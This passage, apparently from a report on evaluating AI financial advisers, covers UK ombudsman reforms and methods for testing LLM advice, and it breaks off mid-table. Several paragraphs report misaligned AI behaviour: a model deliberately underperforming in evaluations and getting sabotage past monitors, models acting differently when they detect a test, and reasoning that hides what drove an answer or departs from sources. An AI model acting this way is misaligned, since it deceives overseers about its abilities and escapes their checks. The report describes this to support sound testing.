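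Consumer groups reply that rules can't anticipate every way of treating someone badly. In November 2026 Which?, Citizens Advice, Age UK and several other organisations published a joint statement against the reforms. According to LBC's *‘Essential lifeline’ for consumers must not be restricted, say organisations*, they fear the ombudsman will stop treating both sides equally and start by assuming the firm was right. The Treasury denies that the reforms would weaken the service, and says they would make decisions more consistent.

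Plevin's case is good evidence for the consumer groups' position. The detailed rules didn't require anyone to tell her about the commission, but the Supreme Court still found the relationship unfair. Under the Treasury's plan, an ombudsman could still consider relevant law that FCA rules don't address. A borrower like her could also go to court, but that is slow and expensive, whereas the ombudsman is free.

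How much protection customers lose will depend on which FCA rules the new test includes. If it includes the Principles for Businesses, a bank that sold a plumber useless cover would fail, because it hadn't treated him fairly. If it includes only the detailed rules, Parliament will have given firms much of what the High Court refused them in 2011. HM Treasury hasn't decided, but it plans to take a power to leave particular rules out of the test or treat them differently, and says this may be needed for the Principles and the Consumer Duty.

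The argument about good industry practice is also separate from the one about hindsight, although firms often present the two together. A firm could observe in 2017 what good industry practice was in 2017. An ombudsman who asks what good firms were doing at the time is therefore applying an ex ante standard, just as an American court does when it compares a trustee with other prudent trustees. Removing good practice from the list would make decisions more predictable and require less of firms, but it wouldn't make those decisions less dependent on later knowledge.

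### The ten-year limit

Even a customer with a strong case can complain too late. At present she must generally go to the ombudsman within six years of the event, or within three years of when she should have realised she had reason to complain, if that is later. Mondaq's *Turning Back Time* describes a 2026 High Court case, *Barclays Bank v FOS*, in which the ombudsman tried to consider older events. The ombudsman argued that a lender has a continuing responsibility to correct an unfair relationship, so each day it fails to do so can count as part of a fresh event. The court rejected this argument, so a customer who complains in time about a recent increase in her credit limit can't use that complaint to reopen the original decision to lend to her.

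The government wants to add an absolute limit of ten years from the act or omission, regardless of when the customer found out. HM Treasury argues that very old complaints are a poor fit for a service meant to be quick and simple, partly because records go missing. Some firms thought ten years was too long. Some consumer groups wanted a longer limit, and others wanted none. English courts already apply an outer limit of 15 years to most negligence claims over hidden financial losses.

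The limit is part of the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which the government introduced in the House of Lords on 19 May 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The Financial Services and Markets Bill 2026–27* (2026). The UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) page shows that the bill moved to the Commons on 15 September, and by 27 November it appeared to have reached the committee stage, where MPs examine a bill in detail. It is not yet law, and MPs can still change it.

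Suppose the saver's adviser was British and put her into a fund charging 0.9% a year when an equivalent one charged 0.3%. If both funds grow by 5% a year before charges, she will be about $8,800 worse off after ten years and about $33,000 worse off by 2048. Under the present rules, she could complain until 2032, or until 2051 if she had no reason to suspect a problem before she retired in 2048. That assumption is generous, because an ombudsman might well say that she should have noticed the published charges much earlier. An absolute limit would end her right to complain in 2036, when she would be 55 and most of the loss would be still to come.

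The government accepts that some harm takes longer than ten years to show, and would let the FCA make exceptions. HM Treasury expects these to cover longer-term products such as pensions, but the FCA hasn't yet proposed them, and some respondents worried that exceptions would undermine the clarity the limit is meant to provide. The exceptions would depend on the product's features, not on the customer's plans for it. If they cover only pensions and the adviser used an ordinary investment account, the saver could lose her right to complain twelve years before she retires, while a colleague who held the same fund in a pension would keep hers.

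## What can be tested in AI advice on the day it is given?

If a saver can lose her right to complain before most of her loss has appeared, what testers can find out on the day of the advice matters a great deal. A court or an ombudsman starts with one case file, often years later, whereas a developer, a regulator or a consumer group can question an AI adviser before anyone follows its advice, and can repeat the question thousands of times with small changes. Some of these tests don't require knowing how the advice turned out or agreeing on the right answer. They look for advice that contradicts itself or barely reflects the client's circumstances, which are faults on almost any view of good advice.

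### Which of the client's details affect the advice?

The suitability rules described earlier require an adviser to consider a client's age, income, time horizon and need for cash as well as her attitude to risk. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, tested whether LLMs do this. They invented 1,000 clients and asked four GPT models to divide each client's money among 20 products, from savings accounts to cryptocurrency. They made the clients' ages, incomes and savings almost unrelated to one another so they could tell which of these details a model was responding to.

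For each type of investment, they then fitted a simple statistical model that predicted the LLM's allocation from the client's details. The fitted model gives every detail an importance, and Ross and Lo scaled these so that they add up to 1. Their measure of concentration is the sum of the squared shares:

concentration = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

Suppose an adviser knows five facts about a client. If one fact has a share of 0.88 and the other four have 0.03 each, the score is 0.88² + 4 × 0.03² = 0.78. If all five have a share of 0.20, the score is 5 × 0.20² = 0.20, the lowest possible with five facts. The score means little if the simple model predicts the LLM's advice badly, so a tester has to check the model's accuracy first.

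For GPT-4o's allocations to shares, the concentration was 0.78, and the simple model explained 88% of the variation. The client's stated risk tolerance was by far the most important factor. It was also the most important factor for the three newer AI models, but by a smaller margin.

| Model | Importance of stated risk tolerance for the share allocation | The same, when the model had to search the web |
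|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% |

GPT-5.4 also used the other details more sensibly. It based the cash allocation mainly on the client's liquid assets, whereas GPT-4o based even that mainly on risk tolerance. Web search had mixed effects. Ross and Lo also report that web search raised GPT-4o's concentration score for shares by 16%, which is hard to reconcile with the fall in the table.

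Ross and Lo conclude that these models mostly consider a client's willingness to take risk and neglect her capacity to bear losses. That would be a serious fault under the British rules, which require a firm to assess both. But Ross and Lo acknowledge that Fieberg and colleagues found the same pattern across 32 LLMs and considered it broadly appropriate. An adviser could reasonably treat attitude to risk as the most important fact about a client, and nobody has established how much weight on it is too much.

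A low score isn't proof of good advice either. The invented profiles included marital status and education, and an adviser that gave those as much weight as the date of retirement would look balanced. A tester learns more by changing one fact that plainly matters. If the saver says she needs all her money in 2029 instead of 2048 and the assistant still recommends putting everything into shares, the tester can mark that as a fault without knowing the ideal portfolio for either date. That advice would expose her to a risk she can't afford, though whether she lost money would depend on the market.

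### The same client, asked twice

Relying on one answer matters more because people do not always answer consistently. The US Survey of Consumer Finances asked the same households in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take, with four possible answers ranging from "substantial" to none. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found that in 41% of the 3,712 households where the same person replied both times, that person chose a different answer in 2009.

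They then tested how such changes affect AI advice. They gave seven LLMs the age, education, income and wealth of 800 of these households and asked what percentage of each household's financial assets should be in shares. They asked each model about every household twice, once with the 2007 risk answer and once with the 2009 answer, and kept all the other facts the same. The table shows how many percentage points the recommendation moved.

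| Model | Average over all households | Households whose answer changed | Identical prompt, asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

The last column shows that randomness in the models explains little of this. A developer who tested an adviser only by repeating the same prompt would think its advice was very consistent. Neither rewording the prompt nor telling the model that it was a fiduciary changed the swings much. The swings averaged 20.4 points for clients under 40 and 10.0 points for those aged 60 and over.

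For the saver with $100,000, a 30-point swing would move $30,000 into or out of shares. If shares grew by 5% a year after inflation and cash kept its value, the difference would be about $58,000 by 2048. But the audit can't show which of the two recommendations was the mistake, so it gives no basis for counting the difference as harm. Bakshi and colleagues say explicitly that they observed recommendations, not outcomes.

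Nor do the swings alone show that the models overreact, because advice *should* change when a client's attitude changes. To estimate how much, Bakshi and colleagues treated each answer as a mixture of the client's true attitude and noise. The best estimate of her attitude then lies somewhere between her answer and the answer that people in her circumstances typically give. The weight on her own answer is

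weight = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

Here ρ is the reliability of the answer, measured as the correlation between people's first and second answers, and R² is the share of the variation in answers that the other facts predict. In the survey ρ was 0.47 and R² was 0.21, so the weight is 0.26 / 0.79 = 0.33. Suppose people like the saver usually choose level 2 on the four-level scale and she chooses level 3. Her estimated attitude is 2.33, and the advice she gets should move a third as much as it would if her answer were perfectly reliable. GPT-6.1 Sol moved its recommendation by about 27 points per level. If that is its natural response to a real one-level difference in attitude, it should have moved by about 9 points for each level in the answer.

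Nobody can observe how a model would respond to a client's true attitude, so Bakshi and colleagues approximated it by telling the models that the risk answer was very reliable. By that measure, the models moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as they should have. The formula also treats every changed answer as noise, although the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews and must have changed some people's minds. If the true reliability was as high as 0.8, six of the models still moved 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as they should have, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's excess was too small to distinguish from zero. Two retests of 171 people in total, six months apart with no crisis in between, produced swings of similar size, from 11 to 18 points. The instability is therefore well established, but the claim that it is excessive depends on assumptions.

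Warning the models that about four in ten people change their answer reduced the swings for most of them, but it also pulled every client towards a middling portfolio. For clients who had refused to take any financial risk, the average recommended allocation to shares rose from 4% to 22%. That might be a useful correction for a client who picked the wrong box, but it overrules a client who meant her answer.

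Models handle an inconsistent answer better if they first ask the client about it. In a further test with 200 of the households, each client's answer was one level away from her previous one. When the models advised immediately, this moved the recommendation by 33.5 points on average. When they first asked about the discrepancy and the client replied that she had picked the wrong statement, the recommendation ended up only 1.9 points from where it would have been without the slip. If she replied that the change was deliberate, the recommendation moved slightly further than it had without the question. The researchers scripted both the question and the replies, so the test shows that the models can use a clear answer, but not that they would ask unprompted or that real clients would reply so clearly.

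The main audit and its checks cost about $98 in fees, so a test like this is cheap enough to repeat for every new model. But an adviser can pass by giving every client the same advice. The assistant that tells everybody to buy one technology company has a swing of zero. Earlier research cited by Bakshi and colleagues found that human advisers often give similar portfolios to quite different people, so some of them would also do well without tailoring their advice.

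### Do the stated probabilities fit together?

Advice about a pension usually contains probabilities, such as the one-in-eight chance of losing buying power. A tester can check whether an adviser's probabilities are consistent with each other, even though nobody can check them against one saver's result. Suppose the assistant tells the saver in one chat that she has a 12% chance of retiring with less buying power than she started with, and in another that she has an 80% chance of retiring with at least as much. Exactly one of these must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 92%.

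The classic way to measure such a mistake is to treat probabilities as prices. Someone who bought a bet paying $1 on each event at the assistant's odds would spend 92 cents in total and be certain to collect $1. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent, meaning it obeys the rules of probability, exactly when no Dutch book exists. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that a tester can check this without knowing which events happened. The check works even though the two answers came from separate chats. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of asking in one conversation whether it will rain and in another whether it will rain and be cold. To be coherent, the second probability can't be higher than the first.

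In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) score incoherence by the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. In the saver's case, staking 50 cents on each event guarantees a profit of 4 cents, so the score is 0.04. The score is also the smallest correction that would make the probabilities coherent, since raising both by 4 points gives 16% and 84%, which add up to 100%.

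Fifteen models each gave probabilities for 14 related events concerning the next day's returns on various shares, each in a separate session. The average score ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, which is too small to matter to a saver, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. A score of 0.199 means that, on average, at least one probability was about 20 percentage points away from any value that would fit with the rest.

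GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities became even less coherent when Andrews and Sarkar added a small remark to the prompt, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way". The largest effects came from saying that the user felt optimistic about the share or had a gut feeling of around 70%. Users often make remarks like these, so a developer who tests an adviser only on prompts without them won't see this effect. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt almost eliminated the incoherence, so the model could produce consistent probabilities when the related questions appeared together.

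The test also works for events that are years away. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about a share's return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead. The scores were between 0.007 and 0.008, three to four times as high as for the next day. But a saver cares about growth over the whole period, which would need a separate test.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes three kinds of check that a tester could apply to the saver's case with a few plain questions. The assistant should give the same probability when the tester rewords a question without changing its meaning. It shouldn't give the saver a higher chance of ending with less than $50,000 than with less than $100,000, because the first outcome is included in the second. And the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%. Models still fail this last check. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the total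 was off by an average of 12 percentage points when Qwen3.8-27B stated its probabilities in words.

When an adviser fails a coherence test, at least one of its probabilities is wrong, even if nobody knows which. Passing shows much less, since a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent, as Andrews and Sarkar note. Among their 15 models, the more coherent ones tended to forecast more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But these were forecasts of one-day returns, and some of the models may have learned the answers in training.

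The technology-company assistant could therefore pass both this test and the retest if it were consistently certain that the company would thrive. To catch it, a tester needs some view of what good advice contains.

### Expert rubrics

A rubric lists specific things an answer should or shouldn't do. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest sets of rubrics for financial and legal questions. Scale AI recruited 182 professionals to write its 1,100 tasks, 600 of them about finance, based on questions that they or their clients might ask. For each task, an expert wrote 10 to 30 criteria that a grader can mark as true or false, each weighted from -10 for a severe error to +10 for something essential. One group of criteria covers how an answer handles uncertainty, and another covers whether a reader can follow and check its process.

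A small invented rubric for the saver's question shows how the scoring works.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about debts and money she may need soon | +9 | No | Yes |
| Recommends a diversified fund for long-term money | +8 | Yes | Yes |
| Warns that she could lose buying power even over 22 years | +7 | Yes | No |
| Compares the fund's charges with those of its rivals | +4 | Yes | Yes |
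| Tells her that shares always recover | −9 | No | Yes |

The positive weights add up to 28. Answer A earns 19 points, or 0.68, and answer B earns 12, or 0.43. Neither score depends on what happens by 2048, and two experts who would choose different portfolios could still agree on every criterion.

The example also shows a weakness of adding up points, since Answer A scored higher without asking the saver anything. A British firm without the necessary information about her would have to withhold its recommendation, however good the rest of its advice was. A rubric meant to test suitability therefore needs some criteria that an answer must meet to pass, whatever its total score. A developer who reports only average scores can hide failures on these criteria.

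PRBench's best scores were 0.51 on all the finance tasks and 0.39 on the harder half. Those scores came from models available in November 2025, so they provide little evidence of what current models can do. A low score is also hard to interpret without a human score for comparison. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), experts graded financial models of Cisco's purchase of the software company Splunk. A human expert scored 77.5% after 20 hours of work, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 69.9%, each in under an hour. This was a single corporate task, very different from advising a saver, but it shows that a professional may fall well short of full marks.

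Rubrics reflect the beliefs of the people who write them. Independent experts who reviewed PRBench's criteria agreed with 93.9% of them, which suggests the criteria contain few obvious mistakes, but this kind of review could miss mistakes that the whole profession shares. For example, a rubric written when trustees considered long-term bonds ideal would have rewarded advice to buy them.

Consumer groups have started to write their own criteria. Consumer Reports' *The Consumer Finance AI Standard* sets out nine principles for financial products that use AI, with procedures for checking each one. Its "duty of loyalty" requires a product to put the customer's financial interest ahead of the company's revenue, and its "duty of vigor" requires it to tell customers about relevant rights and options they didn't ask about. An assistant would fail the duty of vigor if it recommended a share fund to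 a customer without mentioning that her employer would match her pension contributions.

Consumer Reports plans to test products as an ordinary customer, with an account the company doesn't know about. Hand, in *Test AI, Against What?*, argues that this matters because firms usually demonstrate products to testers using prompts the firms have prepared, and because some models behave differently when they detect a test. Hand is a director at Consumer Reports and is arguing for its standard, but the method would catch things that a rubric applied to a laboratory transcript can't, such as a commission that influences which fund appears first.

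A rubric comes closer to measuring harm than the other tests do, because its authors can give the most weight to faults they expect to cost people money. But the weights still reflect only what they expect, and nobody knows how much worse off savers end up after following advice that scores 0.43 instead of 0.68.

### When a language model does the marking

Developers usually have an LLM apply the rubric. On narrow questions, this seems to work about as well as using a second expert. Akyürek and colleagues compared judges on 101 tasks using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement with the experts was 0.61 for GPT-4.1 and 0.54 for Claude Haiku 4.5, while the experts agreed with each other at 0.59. Even the experts disagreed fairly often about whether an answer met a criterion, so small differences between advisers' scores deserve little attention.

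LLM judges are less trustworthy when the question is vague. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026), a review of how firms test financial LLMs, warns that judges can respond to an answer's length, confidence and authoritative tone, and to the order of the answers. *ProfBench* (2025), another set of expert rubrics, addresses judges' tendency to favour answers from particular companies' models.

An explanation can mislead a judge about the advice itself. Ross and Lo asked two LLM judges whether web search had improved the models' explanations. For GPT-5.4 Nano, the judges rated the explanation written with web search as better tailored to the client in 87% of cases. Yet the portfolios themselves had become less tailored. The average similarity between two clients' portfolios rose from 0.33 to 0.42, on a scale where 1 means identical. The judges compared two explanations at a time, one written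 with web search and one without, so they couldn't detect that other clients were getting much the same portfolio.

Atkinson (2026), in *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI*, makes the stronger claim that LLM judges reward fluent advice to act when doing nothing would be better. He tested several systems that advise a university on 800 students, choosing between actions such as a call from a tutor and no action. An LLM judge scored a system that searched a database higher than one that searched text summaries, 0.818 to 0.743. But the first system matched Atkinson's correct answers only 56% of the time on average, while the second matched them 65% of the time.

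This supports the general worry about judges but not the specific accusation. On average, the system the judge preferred recommended unnecessary action less often than the one it marked down, and the judge gave its top score to one of the most accurate systems. Atkinson's figures also conflict in places. In one table, GPT-4o with full student data matched the correct action for 89.8% of students on day 56 of the course, but in another it recommended action for 43.6 percentage points more students than needed it. Both figures can't be true of the same answers. Atkinson works for the company Verificate and was presenting his own system as the alternative.

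The "correct" answers are also questionable because Atkinson's rule for defining them depended partly on whether each student eventually passed. A tutor who called a struggling student in week eight could be marked wrong because the student later recovered. A process-based test should avoid judging decisions by their outcomes in this way.

Needless changes are a concern in financial advice because every switch between funds can incur charges. A tester could check for them without knowing how the funds will perform, by including savers whose arrangements are already sensible and counting how often the assistant tells them to change something. The rubric for those cases should give points for recommending no change, so that a judge that favors long answers has a definite criterion to apply. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* also recommends using several judges and sending cases to an expert when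 they disagree strongly, instead of averaging their scores.

### Does the stated reasoning explain the advice?

Many LLMs write out their reasoning before they answer, in what developers call a chain of thought. Evidence suggests that this text is often an unreliable record of how the model reached its answer, so a grader who applies a process-based standard may be misled by relying on it.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which changing the order of multiple-choice options reduced models' accuracy by up to 36%. The models never mentioned the order in their reasoning and justified whichever answer they had picked. Similarly, an assistant could recommend more shares because the saver sounded cheerful, but give her long time horizon as the reason.

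Models vary a lot in how much their written reasoning affects their answers. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measured how often a written step was necessary for the answer in 16 models. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, the figure was below 18%. For o4-mini, which OpenAI trained specifically to reason, it was between 74% and 88% on five of six tasks, but only 24% on medical questions. A step that isn't necessary may still be true, and a model may not need written steps to answer an easy question.

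*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarizes recent research as showing that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right, but that some models keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. The difficulty of the question therefore probably matters. A grader might trust the working behind a complicated tax calculation more than the working behind "buy a diversified fund", which a model can produce without working it out.

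A model's reasoning can also look responsible when the model has failed to do the task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models would stick to source documents that they had reasons to resist. In 65.1% of its reasoning traces, Claude argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without mentioning it. DeepSeek-V3 did best, with 81.3% of its traces faithful. A reviewer who saw Claude's reasoning but not the original instruction could easily have mistaken the failure for good judgement.

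Newer models aren't necessarily easier to check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is better at controlling its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests with such instructions. It found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning, and Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. None of this concerned financial advice, but OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit models that don't depend on reading their reasoning.

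*Lie to Me* (2026) cites research that distinguishes faithful reasoning from reasoning that a monitor can use, because a model may appear faithful while omitting a key factor. In the saver's case, every sentence about her age and pension might be accurate, but the explanation might not mention the optimistic remark that changed her allocation.

An assistant's stated reasons are still worth grading as a justification for its advice. If it recommends a worldwide share fund and gives sound reasons based on facts available in 2026, the saver has good grounds to follow the advice, however the model arrived at it. But she can't infer that the assistant would advise someone else well. If the stated reasons didn't produce the recommendation, a client who needs her money in three years might receive the same recommendation with a different set of plausible reasons.

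A tester can check whether a fact the assistant called decisive really was by changing it, a method that *Position* (2026) describes. Suppose the assistant says it recommended all shares because the saver won't need the money for 22 years. The tester changes that to three years, changes nothing else, and asks again in a fresh chat. If the assistant still recommends all shares, the time horizon wasn't decisive. The tester can also do the reverse, adding a detail the assistant would never cite as a reason, such as a cheerful remark, to see whether the allocation changes.

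Neither test shows whether the first recommendation was bad for her. An assistant might have the wrong reason for recommending a fund that suits her, in which case the clients most at risk are those with three years to go.

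## Can simulated, early or historical results replace the real ones?

Tests on the day of the advice don't show how much a fault will cost the client, and the saver's actual results won't be known until 2048. A developer who can't wait that long could simulate the years in between, predict the final results from early measurements, score the short-term forecasts in the advice, or test the adviser on a past period whose results are known. All four methods give an answer much sooner, but each relies on an assumption that nobody can fully check before 2048.

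### Simulating a lifetime of advice

A simulation tests advice against many invented futures because the real one is unknown. *AI Financial Advice*, by researchers at MIT and Stanford, used this method to estimate what would happen to people who followed an LLM's advice every year of their adult lives.

They first asked 1,000 US adults to write three messages to an AI adviser: one describing their finances, one asking for advice on spending, and one asking for advice on investing. Real people's messages leave out a lot. The average description of finances was 43 words long, and only about a third mentioned a dollar amount.

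The researchers then built an artificial economy from US data. Its 1,000 simulated people start work at 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and die by 90. Their pay varies at random and they sometimes lose their jobs. They can put savings into bonds, a diversified share fund, a single company's shares, or something riskier such as cryptocurrency. Every simulated year has five steps, which the researchers illustrate with a 26-year-old:

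1. The year begins with the person's circumstances. He earns $68,810 before tax and has $17,938 in bonds and $6,442 in the share fund.
2. The computer picks the messages of a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and swaps in the simulated person's figures. The respondent had mentioned savings of about $80,000, which becomes $24,380.
3. GPT-5.2 replies. It recommends an emergency fund of three to six months' expenses and suggests investing 15–25% of his pay.
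4. A second model, GPT-5 Mini, turns the reply into amounts: $44,378 to spend, $5,400 for bonds and $12,445 for the share fund.
5. The computer draws his next pay and the year's returns at random. At 27 he earns $73,016 and has $23,805 in bonds and $19,505 in shares, and the steps start again.

GPT-5.2 has no memory of earlier years, so its past advice affects the next reply only through what the person now owns.

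The researchers compared the results with what their respondents did and with life cycle theory, economists' standard account of how to spread spending over a lifetime when income is uncertain. The advice did well on the broad principles. More than a fifth of respondents in every age group had less than $10,000, while virtually everyone who followed the advice in the simulation had more than that by age 30. A third of respondents owned no shares, but almost everybody in the simulation owned some, mostly through diversified funds, and the proportion in shares fell after about age 45.

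The advice was worse on the details. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and GPT-5.2 had them cut their spending by about half too, although they had savings for this purpose and spending barely falls in the theory. More than 98% of the withdrawals it recommended in retirement were 4% of savings or less, in line with a popular rule of thumb, but almost everyone would withdraw more under the theory. It also rarely told people to rebalance, which means selling some shares after a rise to keep the portfolio from becoming riskier than they intended. A longer prompt, with full financial details and explicit assumptions, improved the advice on spending after a job loss but not on rebalancing.

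The researchers summarised the advice on saving by working out how patient someone would have to be for it to be ideal. They estimated a discount factor of 1.034, which means valuing next year's spending 3.4% more than the same spending this year. At that rate, spending 22 years from now is valued about twice as much as spending today. Most economists assume that people value present spending slightly more, so by the theory's own standard the advice was to save too much. With the longer prompt, the estimate fell to a more ordinary 0.99.

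### What the wealth gaps depend on

The researchers also ran the simulation with messages from one group of respondents at a time. Every group faced the same random pay and returns, so luck can't explain the differences between groups. A simulation can run the same life twice with different advice, so we know what would have happened under each.

| Who wrote the messages | Compared with | Average wealth at 60 | Main cause |
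|---|---|---|---|
| People who got a financial literacy question wrong | People who got all five right | 4.1% lower ($46,000) | 1.6 points less in shares |
| People who hadn't recently used AI for financial advice | People who had | 5.7% lower ($100,000) | Less saving |
| Women | Men | 4.1% lower ($60,000) | 2.9 points less in shares |

*Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (MIT Sloan, 2026) and *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* (Vereckey) both attribute two-thirds of the gender gap in wealth to what men and women write, and one-third to the model's reaction to the user's gender. The paper supports that split only for one year's advice about diversified shares. The recommended allocation was 0.96 points lower when a woman wrote the message, and 0.54 points lower when the same message included "I am a woman" instead of "I am a man." The researchers warn that these figures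 aren't directly comparable with the lifetime gaps.

The researchers observed what GPT-5.2 recommended, but their estimates of what the advice was worth depend on the returns they assumed. They based those returns on US history, in which shares did unusually well. The gaps for gender and financial literacy come mainly from owning fewer shares. If shares did no better than bonds over the next 40 years, the gender gap would mostly disappear, and the less financially literate group would probably finish slightly ahead, because GPT-5.2 advised it to save more. The gap for AI experience comes from differences in saving, so most of it would remain.

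More wealth doesn't necessarily mean better advice either. Simulated people in the wealthier groups took more risk or spent less when they were young. Since the theory implies that GPT-5.2 recommended too much saving, the group with 5.7% less wealth may have been closer to the ideal.

The researchers repeated the exercise with Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra and found similar patterns. This is good evidence that the results don't depend on one LLM, but all three models gave advice in the same artificial economy, so it doesn't test whether the results depend on that economy. The simulated people also follow every recommendation exactly, so the researchers say they measured the effect of following advice rather than receiving it.

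### Predicting a late result from early ones

A trial with real clients shows what they do with the advice during the trial. If it lasts only six months, the developer needs a surrogate outcome, an early measurement used in place of a later result. Cancer researchers use tumour shrinkage this way when survival would take too long to observe.

One early measurement rarely captures everything that matters, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. Their method needs two sets of data. One is a trial that records who received the advice and what each person's finances looked like after six months, but not how anyone retired. The other is a set of past records with the same early measurements and the late result, but no information about who got the advice. The developer uses the past records to fit a formula that predicts the late result, applies it to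 everyone in the trial, and compares the average prediction for the two groups. In the simplest version, with saving and debt as the early measurements, this amounts to

effect at retirement = w₁ × (effect on saving) + w₂ × (effect on debt)

where the past records supply the weights w₁ and w₂.

The answer is right if three assumptions hold. Unconfoundedness means nothing relevant except the advice differs systematically between the groups, which a lottery ensures. Surrogacy means the advice affects retirement only through the early measurements. Comparability means people with the same early measurements and background have the same average result in the trial as in the past records.

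Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In a randomised trial in Riverside, the programme raised employment by 6.4 percentage points on average over nine years. They hid Riverside's late results, fitted the formula on 13,725 people in three other places, and tried to recover the 6.4-point increase.

| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index's estimate for nine years |
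|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After six quarters, the index was very close to the true figure, while assuming that the early effect would last would have given an estimate nearly double that figure. But a researcher in the 1980s wouldn't have known that six quarters was enough and three was too few. The Riverside data also failed the statistical test for comparability, so the estimate was accurate even though one of its assumptions was false. When Athey and colleagues dropped the surrogacy assumption instead, the six-quarter data were consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. Nearly all of the index's precision comes from this assumption, which nobody can test until the late results arrive. Athey and colleagues suggest building a collection of indices that have matched long-term results in earlier trials, but for pension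 advice those trials would take decades.

Technology companies routinely use early results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that 26 experts at a workshop, mostly from online platforms, largely agreed that an effect rarely changes from good to bad over time. In 200 Netflix experiments, the two-week result led to the same decision as the two-month result 95% of the time. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that after one month a surrogate index gave almost the same estimate as 18 months of actual revenue.

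But early results can reverse. Facebook turned off some of its quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active after a month but less active after two years. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, and even their long experiments were far shorter than the saver's 22 years.

### How a surrogate can get the sign wrong

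The same thing could happen with a pension. In an invented example, a developer gives half of a large group of 45-year-olds an AI assistant that messages them about their investments every day. After six months, those with the assistant are saving $400 a month and the others $300. In past records, each extra $100 a month saved at this stage was associated with $40,000 more at retirement, so the developer predicts a gain of $40,000 per client.

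Ten years later, when a typical client has $210,000 in shares, the market falls by 40%. Clients with the assistant are used to watching their balances daily, and 40% of them panic and sell, compared with 10% of clients without it. Those who sell buy back only after prices have recovered, so each misses out on $84,000, which would have grown to about $150,000 by retirement at 5% a year.

| Average per client | Without the assistant | With the assistant | Difference |
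|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from extra saving | – | $40,000 | +$40,000 |
| Cost of panic selling | $15,000 | $60,000 | −$45,000 |
| Effect at retirement | | | −$5,000 |

The assistant left its clients slightly poorer, although the trial was properly randomised and measured saving correctly. Saving failed as a surrogate for retirement outcomes because the assistant also affected those outcomes through the clients' nervousness, which the developer didn't measure. A larger trial wouldn't have helped, since every client lived through the same calm six months.

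Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes another way it can arise. A website change might greatly increase activity among users who would never cancel their subscriptions but slightly reduce it among those who might, so average activity rises while more people cancel. An assistant could likewise raise average saving by encouraging people who were already secure, while discouraging those who most needed to save.

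Past records can also exaggerate what saving does. Careful people tend to save more and stay calm in a crash, so some of the $40,000 may come from their temperament. An assistant that persuades an impulsive person to save more doesn't make him careful. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) extends the method to cases where a hidden trait affects both the early and the late results, but this requires further assumptions.

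The developer in the example could have done better by also recording how often clients checked their balances and whether they sold after small falls. That helps only if the past records contain the same information and cover at least one crash.

### Scoring the forecasts that come due first

Advice about 2048 usually includes claims about the next year or two. If the assistant attaches probabilities to them, a grader can score each claim when its date arrives. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

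Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose the assistant made four forecasts when it recommended the share fund.

| Forecast for the first year | Probability | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
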